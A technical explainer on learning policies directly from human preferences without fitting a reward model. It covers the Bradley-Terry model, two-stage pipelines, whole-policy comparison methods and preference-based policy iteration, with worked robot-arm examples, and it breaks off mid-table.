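# Learning policies directly from preferences without fitting a reward model

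## Preference data and the two-stage pipeline

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from comparisons of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the agent takes, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the preference-based version, a person instead repeatedly picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. The usual method fits a reward function to these choices and then trains the agent on it. Other methods skip the reward function and use the comparisons to adjust the agent's behaviour, or its estimates of how good each action is, directly.

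Comparisons are attractive because reward functions are hard to write. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) list several difficulties in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for removing visible dirt may cover the dirt up instead. A reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these two purposes conflict. Some outcomes, such as the death of a patient, call for an infinite penalty, which standard algorithms cannot handle. When several goals compete, the designer may not know how much weight to give each one. Comparisons also require less skill from the teacher than demonstrations do, because a person can recognise good movement in a machine with many joints without being able to steer it.

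### A robot arm and a drawer

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. The *state* $s$ is the position of the joints, the gripper and the drawer at one moment, and an *action* $a$ is a small movement of the arm. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *rollout* is a trajectory produced by running the policy. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the one second when the gripper closes on the handle.

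If a reward $r(s,a)$ is available, the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ The standard definitions, as Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give them, build on this sum. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards, so that

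$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The *advantage* is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.

For example, suppose the reward is 1 on the step that fully opens the drawer, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The gripper is holding the handle, and the drawer needs two more pulls to open fully. The best policy pulls twice, so the current state has value $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Pulling now has a Q-value of 0.9 and an advantage of 0. Pausing for one step leaves the arm where it was, so its Q-value is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and its advantage is $-0.09$. Under the optimal policy, no action has a positive advantage, and the *optimal advantage* measures how much worse each action is than the best one.

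### From a comparison to a probability

With preference data, the agent doesn't know the rewards in this example and has only a person's choices between segments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for collecting these choices. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case it was dropped. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Earlier experiments had asked people about whole trajectories. With short clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. The clips usually start from different states, which makes the judgements slightly less reliable, since one clip may look better only because the gripper began nearer the handle.

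To learn from such answers, an algorithm needs a link between choices and rewards. Nearly all of this literature uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring one item is the logistic function of the difference between two scores. The score of a segment is usually its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}},$$

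with $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two sums. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds of a win.

A candidate reward function scores two segments of three steps each. In the first, the gripper closes on the drawer handle and pulls, and the steps receive rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, which sum to 1.4. In the second, the gripper hovers in front of the drawer, and the steps receive 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person picks the first segment with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. If the person does so, the training loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the person picks the second, the loss is about 1.31, and training shifts the rewards to narrow or reverse the gap. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction here to 0.71 and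 caps every prediction at 0.95.

The formula does not determine the rewards uniquely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reward turns the sums into 16.4 and 15.4 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Doubling every reward changes the prediction to 0.88, so the scale of the rewards also reflects how consistent the person is. The order of the rewards within a segment has no effect. A function that assigns 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 to the first segment, rewarding the approach to the handle much more than the pull, fits this answer equally well. Only comparisons with other mixtures of steps can rule it out.

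Using partial return as the score is an assumption. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) reject it in favour of the *regret preference model*, in which people prefer the segment that departs less from optimal behaviour.

### The two stages

The *two-stage pipeline* first fits a *reward model*, a learned function that assigns a number to each state and action, and then trains a policy on it by reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues ran both stages at the same time, which is the *online* form of the pipeline. Their system showed a person pairs of clips from the policy's trajectories to judge, and it kept updating the reward model on the growing set of answers while the policy trained on the model's current output. Their simulated robotics experiments used 700 human answers per task.

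In the *offline* form, the agent has a fixed dataset of recorded movements, and people have compared only some of the dataset's segments. The usual baseline is *P-IQL*, which fits a reward model and then trains a policy with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline algorithm.

1. A reward network $\hat r(s,a)$ trains on the comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry loss above.
2. The reward network assigns a number to every recorded step, including all those that no person has judged.
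3. A critic network learns the Q-function by moving $Q(s,a)$ towards $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$.
4. A value network learns $V(s)$ from the critic through a lopsided loss. At a common setting of 0.9, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so $V$ settles near the value of the better recorded actions.
5. A policy network imitates the recorded actions, each with weight $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$. With $\beta = 10$ and the advantages worked out above, a recorded pause counts only 0.41 times as much as a recorded pull.

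Steps 3 and 4 are designed so that the critic never has to evaluate an action outside the dataset, where its estimates would be guesswork. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) explains this while applying IQL to a very different problem. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) count up to four separately trained networks in a typical pipeline: the reward model, one or two critics and the policy. IQL's value network brings the maximum to five, not counting the slowly updated copy of the critic that stabilizes training.

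This arrangement was still standard in 2026. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, describe most existing methods as two-stage before proposing an alternative. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) improves the choice of questions but still trains its policies with IQL on a fitted reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses the online form, alternating between updates of the reward model and the policy, with a vision-language model replacing the human judge of a simulated robot arm. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, transfer preferences from old tasks to new ones through a learned reward. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which works with real robots, also learns the reward before the policy, but it replaces the usual online reinforcement learning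 algorithm because that algorithm needs too many trials. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, explain that keeping two stages is practical because established offline algorithms can then train the policy.

### Why leave the reward model out

One motive for dropping the reward model is the data and computation it requires. A reward model has to be accurate across all the states and actions the policy may reach, which Hejna and Sadigh say usually takes thousands of labelled comparisons. On Drawer Open, a task from the simulated robot-arm benchmark Meta-World, their two-stage baseline scored 65.9 with 500 computer-generated comparisons and 94.6 with 4,000. Dropping the reward network does not by itself reduce the cost of labelling, since a direct method must learn from the same comparisons, but it does save computation and memory. Hejna and Sadigh's baseline with a simple reward network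 had about 350,000 parameters in total, and a rival pipeline with a transformer as its reward model had 2.9 million.

The reward network's architecture, size, learning rate, batch size and stopping point also need tuning. Hejna and Sadigh found that stopping training too early or too late made the final policy worse. Practitioners usually choose the stopping point by holding out some comparisons as a validation set, but comparisons are the scarcest part of the data, and this leaves fewer for training. Many projects instead stop at a fixed accuracy.

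Errors can also pass from one network to the next. The critic adds up predicted rewards, so a wrong reward at the handle distorts the value of every state on the way to it, and the policy copies the actions those values favour. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the large differences they saw between runs of the same two-stage method to this cascade. The drawer example shows how it can begin. Rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 judge the whole segment as well as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 do, but the critic uses rewards one step at a time, and the first set is badly wrong for individual steps. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, identify this mismatch between training on segments and using the result on single steps as a serious obstacle to policy learning. Yang, Hsu and colleagues also found errors in fitted rewards on two simulated walking tasks. When plotted against the true rewards, those fitted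 with the Bradley-Terry model were bunched in the middle of the range, and agents that relied on them earned much lower returns. A policy may also learn to exploit such errors.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues also object to the second stage because reinforcement learning introduces noisy gradients and unstable value estimates. This is a reason to drop reinforcement learning along with the reward model, but not every direct method does. A method that trains a Q-function on the comparisons still has to keep its value estimates stable.

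A separate reward model is useful too, because it can score new behaviour without asking the person again. Wirth and colleagues also note that a reward for the immediate action does not depend on how the environment responds, so it is often simpler to learn than a value function and easier to transfer to another setting. For example, a reward for pulling smoothly might still work for a heavier drawer, where the old Q-values would be wrong.

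### What counts as "no reward model"

The survey by Wirth and colleagues sorts methods by what they learn from the comparisons. Some learn a *policy*, either by searching for policy parameters that agree with the person's choices or by ranking candidate policies against one another. Some learn a *preference model*, which predicts whether one action beats another in a given state. The agent then takes the action that wins the most pairings. The rest learn a *utility function*, which assigns a number to the immediate worth of an action (as in the two-stage pipeline), the long-term worth of a state, or the worth of a whole trajectory.

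Here, a *direct method* is any method that turns comparisons into a policy without fitting a separate reward model. The survey uses "direct" only for learning a policy, but this definition also includes preference models and utility functions that do not score single steps for later reinforcement learning. For example, the survey lists the 2011 method Preference-based Policy Learning under utility functions, but it counts as direct here because it learns a utility for whole trajectories. Inverse preference learning also counts because it has no reward network, although it fits a Q-function, which can reasonably be called a utility.

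Many direct methods nevertheless imply a reward. The equation for the Q-function can run backwards:

$$r(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')].$$

In the drawer example, pausing with two pulls to go gives $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0$, and the last pull gives $1 - 0 = 1$. These are the example's original rewards, recovered from the Q-values alone. A reward that follows from a learned Q-function or policy, without being fitted itself, is called an *implicit reward*. Hejna and Sadigh build their method on this equation. Contrastive preference learning trains only a policy, and Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues prove that this policy is always optimal for some reward function, however few comparisons it was trained on. These methods remove the reward network and its training run, but they still assume that a single hidden reward explains the person's answers. Preference models over actions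 are the clearest exception, because they can predict that pulling beats pushing, pushing beats waiting and waiting beats pulling, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

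## Comparing whole policies

An algorithm can avoid rewards for single steps by having a person judge complete behaviours. The agent runs a policy from start to finish, the person says whether the result is better than an earlier one, and the algorithm uses the answer to choose the next policy. Three research groups built methods that work this way between 2011 and 2014. One group fitted a score for whole behaviours, another fitted a probability distribution over policies, and the third only counted wins.

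### A loop of demonstrations and rankings

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag designed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) for swarms of small robots. The designer of a swarm knows what the group should achieve but not what each robot should do, so the designer cannot write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate its task. Accurate simulators are also hard to build, because individual robots differ slightly and the computation needed grows faster than the number of robots. However, an expert can watch the robots and judge which behaviour is better.

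The method repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy by running it for a fixed number of steps.
2. The expert ranks the new policy against the earlier ones.
3. A learning-to-rank algorithm fits a *policy return estimate*, which is a score for whole behaviours, to the rankings.
4. The robot tries out new candidates on its own, scores them with the estimate and picks one for the next demonstration.

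The third step needs a description of each policy. In the experiments, a policy was a neural network with 121 weights that turned eight infrared readings into two motor commands. The weights are a poor description because a tiny change in one of them can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything that follows. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* therefore builds the description from the robot's log, so nobody has to supply features such as the distance to the goal. At each step the robot records its sensor readings and motor commands, and a record that is far from all the stored states becomes a new *sensorimotor state*. The description $\mu$ is a histogram of the fraction of time the robot spent in each state.

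The policy return estimate is a weighted sum, $J(\mu) = w \cdot \mu$. The weights solve

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum \xi_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_i - w\cdot\mu_j \ge 1-\xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij}\ge 0,$$

with one constraint for every pair in which the expert ranked policy $i$ above policy $j$. The variables $\xi_{ij}$ let the fit violate a ranking at a cost set by $C$.

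Suppose the drawer-opening arm has three sensorimotor states: hovering, holding the handle and pulling. One policy spends 60%, 20% and 20% of its time in them, another spends 20%, 30% and 50%, and the expert prefers the second. The smallest weights that make the second policy outscore the first by the full margin of 1 are about $-1.54$, $0.38$ and $1.15$. With these weights, a new policy that spends 10%, 20% and 70% scores 0.73, compared with 0.38 for the policy the expert preferred, so it is a promising candidate for the next demonstration.

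The search in step 4 cannot follow a gradient, because the score depends on the network's weights only through the histogram. Akrour and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which perturbs the current weights at random, runs the resulting policies and continues from the best one. They added a bonus for histograms unlike those the expert had seen. Without this bonus, the search would not reward exploration, since a newly discovered state has a weight of zero.

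In a simulated maze, the robot needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the goal, compared with 140 for a version that asked the expert directly, without a learned estimate. On a task where two robots had to explore an arena together, the estimate made learning about ten times faster. The advantage in the maze depended on the histogram, and disappeared when Akrour and colleagues fitted the estimate to the network's weights instead. The rankings were less useful on a small problem, a four-by-four grid. Novelty search, which simply looked for behaviour unlike anything before, found an optimal policy there after 20 demonstrations, while the preference method took about 30. In the maze, where there was far more behaviour to try, novelty search did worse than asking the expert directly.

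A program with access to the robot's true progress gave all the answers in these experiments. The convergence proof is also narrow, covering only a chain of $N$ states in which the agent should keep moving right. It shows that each round has a probability of at least $1/(eN)$ of producing a policy that gets exactly one state further.

### Choosing what to show the expert

The expert's time is the scarce resource, so Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, changed how the robot picks its next demonstration. The expert now compares each demonstration only with the best one so far, which yields one bit of information. After a few answers, many different weight vectors $w$ still agree with everything the expert has said. APRIL takes all of them into account instead of relying on a single best fit. For a candidate trajectory with histogram $u$ and a current best $u^*$, it uses the *expected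 utility of selection*:

$$\text{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max(w\cdot u,\; w\cdot u^*)\right].$$

The maximum appears because the expert keeps whichever trajectory is better. Suppose two weight vectors fit the answers equally well, and the current best scores 0.5 under both. A safe candidate that scores 0.6 under both has an expected utility of 0.6. A risky candidate that scores 1 under one vector and 0 under the other averages 0.5, but its expected utility is $(1+0.5)/2 = 0.75$ because the expert can fall back on the current best. APRIL therefore shows the risky candidate. The expert's answer will also rule out one of the two weight vectors, which an answer about the safe candidate would not do.

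Averaging over every consistent weight vector takes too much computation, so APRIL solves the ranking problem twice for each candidate trajectory, once assuming that the expert will prefer the candidate and once assuming the opposite. It uses each solution to approximate the centre of the weight vectors that agree with the assumed answer, and the inverse of the solution's objective value as a rough measure of how probable that answer is. In artificial tests with 10 to 100 dimensions, this approximation came close to a sampled estimate of the true quantity, though less so as the dimension grew.

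Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard problems, averaging the results over 101 runs and again using a program in place of the expert. In *mountain car*, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The policy was a network with 37 weights, and the program preferred the trajectory that reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it, the one that came closer. In the *cancer treatment* problem, a network with 397 weights set a monthly drug dose for 12 simulated months. Higher doses shrink the tumour but are more toxic, and the program preferred the trajectory with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end.

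The benchmark was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. It found an optimal policy after 7 iterations on average in mountain car and by its second iteration in cancer treatment. APRIL matched it after 15 iterations on both problems. CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, did not match it on either problem during the experiment. Fifteen yes-or-no answers contain far less information than the complete expert trajectory that inverse reinforcement learning received at the start. However, both problems have only two state variables, and the simulated expert never made a mistake.

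People do make mistakes, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag found in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* when they moved to a real robot. A small wheeled robot with a camera had to drive up to a stationary one. One of the researchers watched each 80-step demonstration and touched the robot's front sensors for "better", its back sensors for "worse" or its side sensors for "neither". All five runs reached the target after five answers. In one run, a wrong answer gave the state "nothing in sight" the highest weight and the next policy went wrong as a result, but learning recovered one answer later. The researchers had limited the effect of any single error by adding a noise model, in which the chance of a given answer rises gradually with the difference in score. Learning took more answers on a simulated grid with 25 states and unreliable movement, where only 75% of runs reached the goal after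 60 answers.

### Is the policy return estimate a reward model?

The policy return estimate scores a whole run, but its formula is close to that of a reward model. Because the histogram counts steps, the weighted sum can be split into one term per step. In a run of $H$ steps, each step spent pulling the drawer adds $1.15/H$ to the total, and each step spent hovering subtracts $1.54/H$. This is a partial return in which each sensorimotor state has a fixed reward. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that the weights place a value on individual states, but add that the weights are relative to the policies the expert has seen so far. A state that distinguishes the better policies early in training may lose its weight later, when all the policies visit it.

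The method still counts as direct because it never passes the estimated weights to a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it uses no Q-function to carry the value of a later action back to the earlier ones that made it possible. The search runs each candidate policy from beginning to end and gives it a single score. This avoids the errors that a critic can add, but a single score can't be used to tell which actions improved it.

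In the docking experiment, Akrour and colleagues' method became a two-stage pipeline, because the weights served as ordinary rewards for single states. They defined 16 states by hand and had a model of how actions moved the robot between them. They drew weight vectors that were plausible given the answers and computed the optimal policy for each with policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

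### A probability distribution over policies

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli learn a policy without a score for behaviour. They assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the trajectory that looks more like what this policy would have done. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the target policy's parameters $\theta$ and updates it after every answer. In each query, the expert compares two short trajectories that start from the same state; in mountain car, they last ten steps. Wilson and colleagues argue that short trajectories are easier to judge than the long demonstrations that Preference-based Policy Learning requires.

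The distance $f$ between two trajectories adds up, step by step, how far apart their states and actions are. The distance from a trajectory $\xi$ to a policy is the average over the trajectories $\xi^*$ that the policy would produce from the same start, $d(\xi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}[f(\xi,\xi^*)]$. The likelihood of an answer is then

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_2,\theta)-d(\xi_1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

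where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the expert is. The curve is shaped much like the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model, but its input is a difference in distance to a policy instead of a difference in reward.

Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and one possible target policy lies at a distance of 0.5 from the first trajectory and 1.5 from the second. If this policy is the target, the expert will choose the first trajectory with probability $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$. If the target is instead a second policy with the two distances reversed, the probability is about 0.16. If the expert chooses the first trajectory, the odds in favour of the first policy over the second rise by a factor of about 5.3.

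The resulting distribution has no simple formula. Wilson and colleagues drew samples from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo, a method that uses gradients to find the more probable regions, and took the most probable sample as the learned policy. They also proposed two rules for choosing queries. *Query by disagreement* draws a starting state and two policies from the current distribution, and shows the expert their trajectories if these are likely to differ enough. *Expected belief change* generates many such pairs and picks the one for which the expert's answer should change the distribution most. This second rule did slightly better on most tasks but took about ten times as much computation.

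In mountain car, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Randomly drawn policies often behaved almost identically, so comparing them revealed little. On two other tasks, swinging up a two-link robot and balancing a bicycle, random queries did nearly as well as chosen ones. The robot task took only 25 queries.

These results depend on a simulated expert that compared trajectories by their distance to a known target policy, exactly as the algorithm assumed. A real person might prefer a run that opens the drawer faster than the target policy would, but under the model, every departure from the target counts as a fault. The distance also adds differences in position, speed and action together, whether or not they matter to the task. Wilson and colleagues note that another distance function could be used instead, but someone would have to design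 it.

The updates also take a lot of computation. To find out how well a possible target policy explains an answer, the algorithm has to generate many trajectories with that policy from the query's starting state. Wilson and colleagues assume a simulator that can start from any state. Akrour and colleagues consider this computation the main drawback compared with their own approach, which needs little computation to update beliefs about the score but then has to search for a policy that scores well.

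### Evolution by counting wins

An evolution strategy only requires identifying the best candidates, not measuring how much better they are. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) used this to learn policies without scores or distances. In each generation, their algorithm draws several new parameter vectors, compares the resulting policies, keeps the best few (three of seven in the main experiment) and draws the next generation near them.

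Chance affects how a rollout turns out, so a single comparison says little about two policies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues say that one policy beats another if the expert would prefer its rollouts more often than the reverse. To estimate the win rate, the algorithm runs each policy $n$ times and compares every rollout of one with every rollout of the other. A pair that the expert cannot compare counts as half a win for each side. With probability $1-\delta$, the true win rate lies within

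$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

of the observed one. With 100 rollouts of each policy and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 0.14. Those rollouts give 10,000 comparisons, but the margin depends on $n$ and not on $n^2$, because the comparisons reuse the same 200 rollouts.

A *racing algorithm* decides how many rollouts each policy gets. After every round it recalculates the margins and stops comparing two policies once one is clearly ahead. It keeps a policy once it is certain to be among the best and discards it once it can no longer be. Closer contests need more rollouts. If a policy's win rate against its closest rival differs from one half by $\Delta$, the policy needs about $\ln(2K^2 n_{\max}/\delta)/(4\Delta^2)$ rollouts, where $K$ is the number of policies and $n_{\max}$ is the maximum number of rollouts per policy. With seven policies, a limit of 100 and $\delta = 0.2$, a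 policy that wins 60% of the time against its closest rival needs 270 rollouts. This exceeds the limit, so the guarantee of a correct selection no longer applies.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues also used the cancer problem, with six months of treatment. Their preference rule put survival first. If both patients survived, it favoured a treatment only if neither peak toxicity nor final tumour size was worse, and otherwise left the pair undecided. After 10,000 simulated treatments, no competing method had both lower toxicity and smaller tumours than theirs.

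The study also shows how much a result can depend on the measure. Busa-Fekete and colleagues changed the simulation so that fewer patients died, then retrained the methods. The preference-based policies earned no more reward than random or constant doses, yet more of their patients survived than under any other method. The reward function gave $-60$ for a death and smaller amounts for changes in health, and these values evidently did not reflect the priority on survival.

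A program applied the preference rule, so the huge number of comparisons took little effort. Busa-Fekete and colleagues recognise that a human judge would be expensive and suggest training a model to make some of the comparisons. That would bring back a learned model of the person's preferences, though not necessarily one that assigns rewards to single steps.

### When the winners form a cycle

Counting wins may not produce a best policy. Suppose a person always prefers the rollout that leaves the drawer wider open, and three policies each have three equally likely results:

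| Policy | Drawer opening (cm) |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 |

There are nine equally likely pairings of a rollout from A with a rollout from B, and A wins five of them. B also wins five out of nine against C, and C wins five out of nine against A, so each policy beats one rival and loses to the other. The person is consistent, since a single number, the width of the opening, explains every choice. The cycle arises because the rule counts wins and ignores their size. All three policies open the drawer by 5 cm on average. If A's best result were 29 cm instead of 9, its average would rise to 11.7 cm, but the win rates would stay the same.

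Busa-Fekete and colleagues handle cycles with the *Smith set*, an idea from voting theory. It is the smallest non-empty group in which every member beats every policy outside the group. If a fourth policy, D, always leaves the drawer shut, the Smith set is A, B and C, since all three beat D and no smaller group qualifies. For example, A alone doesn't qualify because it loses to C. If one policy beats all the others, it is the only member of the Smith set.

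The racing algorithm finds members of the Smith set by ranking policies on how many rivals they beat. A, B and C beat two rivals each, and D beats none. Members of the Smith set always rank above the other policies. If $m$ of the $K$ policies belong to the set, each member beats all $K-m$ policies outside the set. A policy outside the set loses to every member, so it beats at most the other $K-m-1$ policies outside it.

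If the algorithm keeps three of the four policies in the example, it keeps A, B and C, but if it keeps only one, it may keep any of those three. The Smith set excludes clearly worse policies but does not rank the policies in the cycle. The guarantee also covers only one round of selection, so the search could in principle keep moving around a cycle from one generation to the next.

Buffet and colleagues describe a later solution that lets the agent pick a policy at random before each run. An agent that picks A, B or C with equal probability wins half of its comparisons against each of them, counting a tie as half a win. No policy in the example beats this mixture. The mixture is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the player with the preferred rollout wins. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching.

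### What limited these methods

The largest policy had 397 weights, roughly a thousandth of the size of Hejna and Sadigh's two-stage baseline. Evolution strategies change all the weights at random and use only the outcome of the whole run. As the number of weights grows, fewer random changes improve the policy, so the search needs more runs. Wilson and colleagues used gradients to explore the distribution over policies, but their policies had at most 100 parameters and relied on hand-chosen features of the state.

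Describing whole behaviours was a second difficulty. Wirth and colleagues list the methods of Akrour's and Wilson's groups among those that require trajectory features. The histogram of sensorimotor states needs no expert knowledge, but the number of states grows exponentially as the descriptions become finer. The histogram also discards the order of events. Opening the drawer and then closing it can give the same histogram as closing it and then opening it, although only the second sequence leaves the drawer open. Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoid trajectory features, but their method needs many more comparisons.

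The method's most serious limit was the number of rollouts it needed. In the 2011 maze, the expert saw 39 demonstrations, but between one demonstration and the next the robot ran ten rounds of seven candidates, each for 2,000 steps. That makes more than 2,500 runs the expert did not see, or about six days of continuous driving at ten steps per second. The method was meant for robots without a good simulator, but a search on this scale is practical only in simulation. The number of questions to the expert is therefore a poor measure of how much running the method requires.

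Much of this inefficiency comes from judging a long run with a single answer. Akrour and colleagues suggest that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of a trajectory, yet the answer applies to all 2,000 steps. Ranking the actions available in one state ties each comparison to a single decision. Later online methods use comparisons to estimate the direction in which to change the policy, so they do not have to rely on random changes.

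## Ranking actions: preference-based policy iteration

An agent can compare two actions in a state by trying each from that state and then following the same policy. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) used such comparisons to rank the actions available in each state. *Preference-based reinforcement learning: a formal framework and a policy iteration algorithm* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) extended the work and added a theory of preferences between trajectories, policies and actions.

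### Policy iteration with rollouts

Both papers build on *policy iteration*, which improves a policy in rounds. Each round works out the Q-function of the current policy $\pi$ and then switches to the action with the highest value in every state:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The new policy is at least as good as the old one, and once a round changes nothing, the policy is optimal. The exact calculation requires a full model of the environment. A version from 2003, which Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Rollout sampling approximate policy iteration*, describe and improve, replaces the calculation with simulated runs:

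1. The algorithm samples a set of states.
2. In each state it tries every action in turn and lets the current policy choose all later actions, up to a fixed number of steps.
3. It repeats this $K$ times per action and averages the returns.
4. If one action is better than all the others by a statistically significant margin, the algorithm records the state with that action as its label.
5. A classifier, which is a program that assigns a label to each input, trains on the recorded states. It becomes the next policy, and the cycle starts again.

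The classifier also chooses actions in states that the algorithm never sampled. These approximations remove the guarantee that each round improves the policy, but in practice the method finds good policies within a few rounds.

Rollouts use the most computation. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis derive a rule for when to stop sampling a state. With three actions, a 10% limit on the chance of error and differences in return that span a range of 1, sampling stops once the best action leads the runner-up by at least $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2c)}$ after $c$ rollouts of each action. A lead of 0.5 takes 6 rollouts per action to confirm, and a lead of 0.1 takes 150. The original algorithm used most of its rollouts on states where the actions hardly differed. Giving priority to the more promising states reduced the number of rollouts by up to a factor of ten.

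### Keeping the other comparisons

Suppose the robot arm is holding the drawer handle and can pull it, jiggle it or let go. The algorithm tries each action five times, following the current policy after each try, and measures how far the drawer is open at the end.

| First action | Drawer opening in five rollouts (cm) | Average (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | 9, 7, 10, 8, 6 | 8.0 |
| Jiggle | 8, 10, 6, 9, 8 | 8.2 |
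| Let go | 2, 0, 3, 1, 1 | 1.4 |

To compare two actions, the algorithm can pair their rollouts in the order shown and count wins. Pulling wins two out of five against jiggling, which doesn't show which is better. Pulling and jiggling each win all five against letting go. If two actions were equally good, the first would win all five with probability only 1/32.

A best-action classifier gets no training example from these 15 rollouts, because no action clearly beats both others. Preference-based policy iteration records two preferences, pulling over letting go and jiggling over letting go. It also keeps more information when there is a clear winner. If pulling had also beaten jiggling, the classifier would have recorded only "pull" and lost the result that jiggling beats letting go. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that the original 2003 formulation discarded somewhat less information,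 since it could still mark an action as certainly not the best.

The preferences train a *label ranker*, which puts a fixed set of labels in order for each input. Here the inputs are states and the labels are actions. Cheng and Fürnkranz's groups used a simple form of label ranking, with one classifier for every pair of actions. For a given state, the classifier for actions $i$ and $j$ outputs a number $f_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which counts as a vote for $i$, and the remainder $f_{ji} = 1 - f_{ij}$ goes to $j$. The ranker sorts the actions by their total votes,

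$$F(i) = \sum_{j \ne i} f_{ij}.$$

In a new state, the classifiers might give pulling 0.6 against jiggling and 0.9 against letting go, and give jiggling 0.8 against letting go. Pulling then has 1.5 votes, jiggling 1.2 and letting go 0.3, so the policy pulls. If the agent is exploring, it can use the rest of the ranking to choose what to try next. The classifier for pulling and jiggling learned nothing from the 15 rollouts above, but it can learn from states where the two actions differ more.

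### Balancing a pole and driving up a hill

In the first case study of their 2012 paper, Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether the extra preferences help. They used mountain car and the *inverted pendulum*, a task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Both tasks normally have three actions: full force in either direction, or none. The researchers also divided the same range of force into 5, 9 and 17 actions, so that neighbouring actions had more similar effects and one action was less often clearly the best. Random noise in the force made the outcomes vary.

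The experiments compared three algorithms that used the same kind of rollouts. The first trained a classifier on the best actions. The second trained a label ranker, but only on preferences for a clear winner over the other actions. The third, preference-based policy iteration, trained the label ranker on every significant difference between two actions. Each algorithm ran with 10 to 200 sampled states, a maximum of 10 to 200 rollouts per action, and three significance levels. Ten repetitions of each of the 75 combinations made 750 runs for every task and number of actions. A run succeeded if its policy balanced the pole for more than 1,000 steps (100 seconds) or got the car to the top in fewer than 75 steps.

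As the number of actions grew, the best success rate fell for both algorithms that depended on a clear winner, while it stayed roughly constant for preference-based policy iteration. The second algorithm also had a label ranker, so the advantage must have come from the additional preferences. The rollout data show how many there were:

| Task | Actions | States used, clear winner required | States used, any pair | Possible preferences obtained, clear winner required | Possible preferences obtained, any pair |
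|---|---|---|---|---|---|
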